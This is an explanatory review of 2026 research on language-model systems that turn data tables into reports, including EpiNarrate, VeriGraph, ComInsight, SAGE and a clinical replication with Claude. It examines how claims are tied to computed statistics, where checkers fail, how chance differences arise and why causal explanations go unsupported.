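A person can choose the statistics for two clinics in a minute, but a large dataset contains too many possible comparisons to choose from by hand. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reports on COVID-19 projections. Its example dataset, with five scenarios, three outcomes, four population groups, 50 regions, 52 weeks and 23 levels of uncertainty, would hold about 3.6 million values, though the paper gives the total as 1.6 million.

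EpiNarrate generates a list of candidate facts before any writing starts. A language model first reads the scenario descriptions and identifies what varies between them. In one set of five scenarios, the baseline had no vaccination, and the other four had campaigns that differed in whom they covered (high-risk people or everyone eligible) and when they started (at the usual time or early).

The system then applies rules that allow it to compare two campaigns only if they differ in a single respect. It excludes the pairing of an early campaign for everyone with a later one for high-risk people, because they differ in both timing and target group. It may also compare the baseline with a group of similar campaigns, or two groups that match in every other respect. For the clinics, such rules would exclude comparing morning waits at A with afternoon waits at B, because a reader couldn't tell whether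 the clinic or the time of day made the difference.

The program calculates the percentage change for each valid comparison. To find surprising results in individual states, a separate step estimates what each value would be if it followed the overall totals for regions and types of measure, then ranks the values by how far they are from that estimate. One flagged result was that people aged 65 and over made up an unexpectedly large share of projected deaths in Alaska. Experts did not consider every flagged result worth reporting.

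Finally, the model writes the summary. Before each bullet point, it must list the comparisons it is using, copy their values, show any arithmetic and confirm that every number in the bullet appears in that working. The system removes the working from the finished text and saves it for auditors.

Datta and colleagues compared EpiNarrate, which mainly runs on the small open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, with GPT-5.5 on three rounds of projections. Another model extracted and checked the numerical claims. Coverage is the share of an expert report's main findings that the summary included, with half credit for partial matches.

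| Round | EpiNarrate: correct claims | GPT-5.5: correct claims | EpiNarrate: coverage | GPT-5.5: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% of 26 | 100% of 15 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 18 | 89% of 34 | 88% of 28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 19 | 100% of 30 | 100% of 13 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

On this evidence, EpiNarrate was no more accurate per claim than GPT-5.5, but it made 90 claims to GPT-5.5's 56 and covered more of the important findings. GPT-5.5 received only a sample of the rows, which may explain some of what it missed. Matching GPT-5.5's accuracy is still a good result for a much smaller model. When Datta and colleagues had the small model plan and then write the summaries without EpiNarrate's structure, the checker confirmed at most 20% of its claims in any round. Some claims failed because the text gave a death count without naming the scenario, so the checker could not match it to the data.

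The checker may have favoured EpiNarrate. It compared each number with the table of comparisons, the expert report and the working that EpiNarrate had saved, so a number could match the model's own working even if that working was wrong. This also makes it harder to explain why accuracy fell from 100% to 70% when the researchers removed the written working. The model may have made more mistakes without it, but the checker had also lost one of its sources.

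A model given correct figures can still misdescribe them. In one case, the calculated changes in deaths were −6.6%, +0.4% and −8.4%, but the summary reported that deaths fell by 6.6% to 8.4%, as if all three changes were decreases. The program could have prevented this by also calculating the range, which would have given the model "from an 8.4% fall to a 0.4% rise" to copy.

### Declining when a statistic is missing

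Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, apply the same idea to answering users' questions. Their assistant draws on a survey of how Florida residents prepared for Hurricane Milton in 2024. A program stores the distribution of answers to each survey question and cross-tabulations of pairs of questions, based on 757 respondents. The model identifies the relevant survey questions, retrieves the stored results and answers using only those results.

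One user asked whether people with flexible work schedules felt less stress while preparing. The assistant replied that 26.2% of those with very flexible schedules were not at all stressed, compared with 9.6% of those whose schedules were not flexible. Another user asked whether people who had been through several hurricanes started preparing earlier. The assistant found separate results for hurricane experience and for when people started preparing, but no table that combined them, so it declined to answer.

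The assistant was right to decline, given what it had retrieved. The distributions alone cannot show whether experienced people prepared earlier, just as the number of patients at each clinic and the number who waited over 30 minutes in total cannot show where the long waits occurred. But a program could probably have answered the question by building the missing table from the individual survey responses. A system that can request new calculations would avoid some of these refusals, but it would leave the choice of what to calculate to the model.

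The researchers assessed only three exchanges and call this part of their work a demonstration. It shows that a model can decline in such a case, but not how often it would over hundreds of questions.

### Statistics compared with charts

Statistics give the model exact values, but a chart can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to calculate. Suppose the waits at A in the clinic data had been 12, 12, 12, 18, 20 and 46 minutes. The number of patients, minimum, mean, median and maximum would be the same as before, so the model would receive the same statistics. A dot plot would show three dots stacked at 12. That might be a coincidence, or the booking software might fill in 12 minutes whenever a receptionist leaves the field blank.

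| What the report needs | Computed statistics | Dot plot |
|---|---|---|
| The mean wait at A | The model copies 20 | The model has to estimate it |
| The 46-minute wait | Appears if the list includes the maximum | Appears as an isolated dot |
| Three identical waits | Appear if the program counts repeated values | Appear as a stack |
| The reason for a long wait | Missing | Missing |

A histogram would be worse than a dot plot for estimating the mean, because it hides the individual values. Computed statistics also work with models that cannot read images, and the list of statistics for 5,000 patients can be as short as the list for twelve.

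Neither Caut and colleagues nor Sterbentz and colleagues gave their models a chart, so their results can't be used to compare charts with computed statistics. The closest evidence, from the chart descriptions for blind and partially sighted readers, slightly favoured text over the image for quoting figures. But expectations can still influence a model that is given text, as Altman and Couch found when they gave one model another model's written description of a plot.

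Giving the model a chart and the numbers together is risky because models rarely mention it when the two disagree. It is safer to use the chart first and the statistics second. A person or a vision-language model finds a stack at 12 in the dot plot, and the program is then run to count repeated values. The writing model receives "three of six patients have a recorded wait of exactly 12 minutes" as one more sentence to rewrite. If there is no such stack, the count will show that before the claim reaches the report.

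## Unsupported explanations in full reports, and checks on each claim

People who commission a report usually want more than a description. A manager who reads that one patient at clinic A waited 46 minutes will ask why it happened, whether it matters, whether it will happen again and what to do about it. The manager cannot answer any of these questions from the twelve waiting times alone.

| Sentence in the report | Kind of claim | What the writer would need |
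|---|---|---|
| Waits at A rose after staff cuts | Cause | Dates, staffing levels and a record of what else changed |
| The 46-minute wait is unacceptable | Importance | A standard, such as a 30-minute limit |
| Waits at A will average 25 minutes next year | Forecast | Earlier years' waits and a reason to expect the trend to continue |
| A should hire another receptionist | Advice | The cause of the long wait, the cost and the alternatives |

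Converting a table into a chart or statistics cannot add information that the table lacks. Imagine two health services with identical tables. In one, managers cut staff at A and waits rose. In the other, neither staffing nor waits have changed for years. Dot plots and medians would be the same for both services, so a model given the rows, the plot or the medians has no basis for distinguishing between them, and any mention of staff cuts would be a guess.

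If it had dates and staffing levels as well, a program could check whether waits rose after the staff cuts. That would not prove that the cuts were responsible, because a winter flu outbreak might have brought in more patients at the same time. If waits rose just as much at B, where nobody cut staff, the cuts would be a poor explanation.

Claims about importance are easier to fix. If the health service supplies a 30-minute limit, "unacceptable" becomes "over the limit", which a program can check.

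### A story about random differences

A model may also explain a difference that has no cause beyond chance. Adam Kucharski reported in a blog post that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, described national differences between identical sets of survey answers. Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, repeated the test with labels such as "country one" in place of real names. Copilot still described differences and gave the five unnamed countries the flags of Canada, Brazil, Japan, Germany and South Africa. Claude Opus 4.6 ran code on the same files and found that every country had the same answers.

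To remove the obvious clue, Frailey then had Claude write 1,000 different answers, assigned them to five countries at random, and had Claude analyse the result. Claude produced charts and a short write-up of "real but moderate" differences in features such as the opening verb and how certain people sounded, although any differences in the sample came from the random assignment.

This was an informal test, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake. But differences like these are bound to appear by chance. Suppose five countries have 200 answers each, and 30% of all answers begin with "I want". By chance alone, a country's share will typically differ from 30% by about √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest shares will average about 7.5 points.

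An accurate bar chart might therefore show 26% for one country and 34% for another. A sentence that reports these percentages is faithful to the data, but it is a mistake to say that the people of the two countries really differ, or to explain the difference by national character. The chart can encourage this mistake because, without error margins, a bar looks the same whether it stands for 200 answers or 200,000.

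Comparing more features makes a false discovery more likely. If a model compares 20 independent features and reports any difference that chance would produce one time in twenty, the probability of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Before the model writes anything, software can test whether a difference between countries could be due to chance. It can shuffle the country labels a thousand times and record the gap between the highest and lowest share each time. If the actual gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the software can add "this difference is within the range expected by chance" to the computed statistics.

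### A wrong headline on a correct chart

The text beside a correct chart can still be wrong. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics*, a blog post from July 2026, describes an episode of the online show Chart Chat in which four data visualisation specialists remade a chart of active workers and retirees. One of them built a dashboard with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and edit programs. The dashboard's headline put the "peak worker surplus" in 2008, but its line chart showed the widest gap in 2001, at 5.1 million. The headline also gave the wrong surplus for 2008, which was 2.4 million.

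The headline was fixed text in the page's HTML, so nothing recalculated it from the data. None of the four specialists noticed a problem with it during several rounds of revision or the recording of the show. Afterwards, an audience member asked whether the dashboard contained errors, and a quick check showed that the surplus was wrong. The wrong year was discovered only when one of the specialists wrote the blog post.

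Nobody established where Claude went wrong, but the error lasted because each version copied the headline from the one before. A page that computed the year of the widest gap from the data would have shown 2001, and would have updated if anybody had corrected the data.

### Binding claims to variables

Several research systems try to prevent such errors by linking each claim to the calculation behind it. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to build its answers from recorded claims. For the clinics, it would work like this:

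1. The model writes code that calculates the mean wait at A and stores the result, 20, in a variable.
2. A command called "bind" inserts the variable into a sentence, such as "The mean wait at A was … minutes". The software rejects the command if the variable does not exist.
3. A command called "infer" derives a new claim from earlier ones and records the reasoning.
4. The model submits the claims that answer the question. A language model can then turn them into a report, with instructions to use nothing else.

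A reader can trace each sentence back through these steps. In one example, a warehouse has 120 items, uses 30 a day and waits six days for a delivery. The model combines three facts: the stock will last four days, this is two days too short, and the warehouse has a higher shortage risk than the other two. From these it infers that this warehouse should be restocked first. So data can support advice when the goal is clear, although this advice also assumes that demand will stay at 30 a day.

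The trace is reliable only if the data it starts from is correct. In the warehouse example, the model typed the table into its own code. If it had miscopied a cell, the software would still have accepted every later step.

Jin and colleagues measured the share of claims in each answer that a separate model judged to have enough support in the system's recorded evidence. VeriGraph scored 87.6%, and the best conventional agent, GPT-5.4 with a tool for running Python, scored 78.5%. Jin and colleagues report a 14-point lead for VeriGraph, but that is its lead over Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 73.6%.

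The comparison favours VeriGraph because the judge checked the systems against different kinds of evidence. For the conventional agents, it used passages that a program picked from a long record of reasoning, code and output. For VeriGraph, it used the system's own list of claims, so a sentence that repeated a badly described value from the list could count as supported. A high score also doesn't mean the answers are useful. One partly trained version of VeriGraph scored 95.0% on this measure but only 37.8 on the overall task, compared with 73.7 for the full version.

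During VeriGraph's training, a judge model penalised inferences that introduced speculative causes. VeriGraph may have learned to avoid such inferences, but no judge checks them when it is in use, and the software would not stop it from inferring that staff cuts had lengthened the waits.

In an example report on 138,236 card payments, a claim that fee rates ranged from 10% to 99% and averaged 54.3% also got through. A payment company could hardly charge merchants more than half of every sale, so the column was almost certainly in another unit, such as hundredths of a percent. The code probably averaged the column correctly, and the model then attached the wrong unit.

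Another claim, about where fraud is concentrated, cites three dispute rates that can all be correct but are not independent evidence. The rates are 42.28% for payments with the code G, 10.65% for credit cards, and 10% for one merchant's payments with one card brand. The model's reasoning was that these facts "independently identify" risky channels. But code G accounts for nearly all disputes in the dataset, about 10,766 (42.28% of 25,463 payments) out of about 10,769 (7.79% of 138,236). Other cards had no disputes, so the credit card rate counts the same disputes again.

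### A query behind every finding

*Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (Lin, Liu and Tang, 2026) describes ComInsight, a system that computes many small findings before it writes a report. A program fills in query templates for maxima, averages, correlations, trends and other patterns, then runs the queries on the database. Statistical rules and a small language model discard about 85% of the results. The system links related findings, and GPT-5.5 combines them into broader conclusions. The queries stay attached as evidence.

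The statistical rules would remove many of the chance differences in Frailey's test. When the program compares groups, it keeps a group only if its value is more than two standard errors from the overall mean, with a correction for the number of comparisons. However, the rules keep every maximum and minimum. One of five random countries must have the highest share of "I want" answers, so the rules would keep that finding, and only the small language model could reject it.

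On T2R-bench, the report-writing benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, ComInsight averaged 83.5%, compared with 64.61% for GPT-5.5 alone. Its numerical accuracy was 26.5 percentage points higher, and its coverage of the main findings rose from 49.8% to 73.7%. It is unclear how much of these large gains came from the queries. When GPT-5.5 joined the individual findings into a report, the average was again 64.61%. If both figures are right, the findings and their attached queries did not raise the average until ComInsight combined them. The identical averages could also be a copying error.

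ComInsight tests causal claims more strictly than the other systems do. The two time series must pass a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one improve predictions of the other. A language model must also judge that the causal link is plausible and unlikely to have another explanation. Lin and colleagues treat the claims that pass both checks as hypotheses.

That caution is justified. If flu kept receptionists at home one week and filled the waiting room the next, low staffing would help predict long waits even if it had no effect on them. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Ten unrelated series form 90 ordered pairs, and with a 5% threshold about four or five pairs would pass the Granger test by chance, although ComInsight's other conditions would remove some of them.

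ComInsight averaged 83.5% on T2R-bench with its causal findings and 76.75% without them. None of the benchmark's three measures tests whether a stated cause is true, so a system may score higher by adding plausible but wrong explanations.

The paper's opening example has the same weakness. It suggests that revenue growth lagged in North China because 38% of deliveries there were late, compared with 12% in East China. Queries can confirm both percentages, but the regions may differ in many other ways, and the comparison does not show which difference affected revenue.

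### Withholding figures that fail a check

Other systems remove a figure if a program cannot confirm it. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (Singh and Sharma, 2026) describes a commercial system that writes business reports. A language model defines the steps that produce each figure and supplies a separate evidence query. An ordinary program runs the query and accepts the figure if it is within 1% of the query's result, the same tolerance as in MM-ReportBench.

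If a figure fails, the system hides the whole panel that contains it. If no panels are left, it hides the report. The charts, headline figures and tables all use the same stored results, which should prevent a mismatch like the one on the Chart Chat dashboard.

The paper does not measure how much this reduces errors. The system produced seven reports for one company, but the paper gives no count of the figures it blocked. Singh and Sharma also limit their claim to arithmetic. The check confirms that a figure matches its query, but not that the query uses the right business definition. The same model writes both calculations, so it can make the same mistake in both.

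*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, an automated research system that restricts the numbers in its tables in two stages. Before the language model drafts a paper on the system's experiments, it receives a list of the numbers it may put in tables. A program then checks the draft's tables and puts dashes in place of any number that is not within 1% of a recorded measurement.

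The program checks only the tables. In one paper, it blanked a standard deviation that it could not confirm, but the text still gave the value as 0.0002. Another paper named the wrong dataset. The program also removed correct figures because it misread the commas in large numbers, turning 13,365,000 into "13,---,000". One paper lost 24 correct values this way before the researchers fixed the fault.

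Ma and colleagues did not measure how many invented numbers the check removed. A strict review of eight of the papers scored them 2.25 out of 10 on average and found blank or damaged results tables in all eight. Much of the low score was due to the experiments, which were often too narrow.

A long list of measurements also makes accidental matches likely. Suppose the list holds 100 values between 10 and 100, spread randomly on a logarithmic scale. An invented number drawn in the same way has about a 58% chance of falling within 1% of one of them. With only ten values, the chance is about 8%. A program could avoid most accidental matches by comparing each cell only with the measurement for its own row and column.

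### Errors that pass the checks

A sentence about the clinics can mislead even when a program confirms every number in it.

| Error | Example | Why the number passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | The model averages the length of appointments and calls the result the average wait | The query reads the same column |
| Wrong definition | The report counts waits from the booked time, but the health service counts them from arrival | The query uses the same definition |
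| Selective emphasis | "Nobody at B waited more than 24 minutes, but one patient at A waited 46" | Both numbers are correct |
| Unsupported cause | "After the staff cuts, waits at A averaged 20 minutes" | The average is 20 |

A person who knows the data can catch the first two errors by reading the query, which is a good reason to keep the query with the report. Selective emphasis is harder to catch because each sentence is true. The sentence in the table makes B look better, but a report that gave only the medians, 15 minutes at A and 20.5 at B, would favour A. Requiring the same statistics for both clinics would limit the model's freedom to choose which ones to report.

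A report generator could flag words that suggest a cause, such as "because", "due to" and "after", and ask for a source outside the dataset. If nobody can supply one, the report can still give the figure without the explanation.

### How instructions changed a clinical analysis

More detailed instructions can also prevent some errors. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, using a published study of eye injections at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The study's data and code were public, so the researchers could compare the model's results with the originals.

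They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data but neither the paper nor its code. They used three levels of instruction and three versions of the Claude product, with three runs of each combination, or 27 in all. In nine runs, Claude only had to suggest research questions. In another nine, it received the aims of the study, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan, and one of these runs failed completely.

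One of the main results in the original study was that an eye's rate of reaching good vision was 1.434 times as high for every five more letters it could read on a chart at the start. The table compares the runs with the original study. A result is close if it is within 0.01 of 1.434 after conversion to the same scale.

| Result | Aims only | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 9 | 8 |
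| Same number of eyes as the study (5,978) | 2 | 7 |
| Effect of starting vision close to the study's | 7 | 4 |
| Fully satisfactory write-up | 4 | 4 |

The detailed plan helped Claude select the right eyes. Without it, seven runs included only 5,794 eyes, because the code used a strict inequality where the study had not. The same mistake could easily affect the clinic counts. At clinic A, two patients waited more than 15 minutes, but four waited 15 minutes or more. A query would confirm either count, so checking the figure alone would not show which one the report needed.

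But the detailed plan also led to a new error. It included an instruction, with reasons, to leave the number of injections out of the formula, but several runs included it anyway, which lowered the estimated effect to between 1.22 and 1.26. With so few runs, the fall from seven close results to four could be partly chance, but it is still unsafe to assume that a model has followed a plan because it has read one.

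The summaries of results nearly always matched the output of Claude's code, so checking them against that output would have missed most of the errors. When asked separately, Claude could recall the published figure of 5,978 eyes, but its reports gave 5,794, the number its code had produced. In Couch and Altman's plotting tests, by contrast, models often reported what they expected instead of what the chart showed.

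A run with the detailed plan produced a reversed result, in which eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for less time. Claude copied this serious error accurately into the write-up, called the result paradoxical and confidently explained it. In a run with only the aims, Claude concluded that one drug was better at helping eyes reach good vision, although the original study had found no such difference. Claude was often careful about causes in the write-ups, and in several it stated that the data could not show that a treatment caused an outcome.

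Wu and colleagues tested one model on one cleaned dataset, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Agreement with the original study doesn't prove that an analysis is right. The researchers found that the original study's statistical model violated one of its assumptions and did not account for patients who contributed two eyes. None of Claude's first runs tested that assumption. When the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic checks in a later round, Claude did them in 17 of 18 runs.
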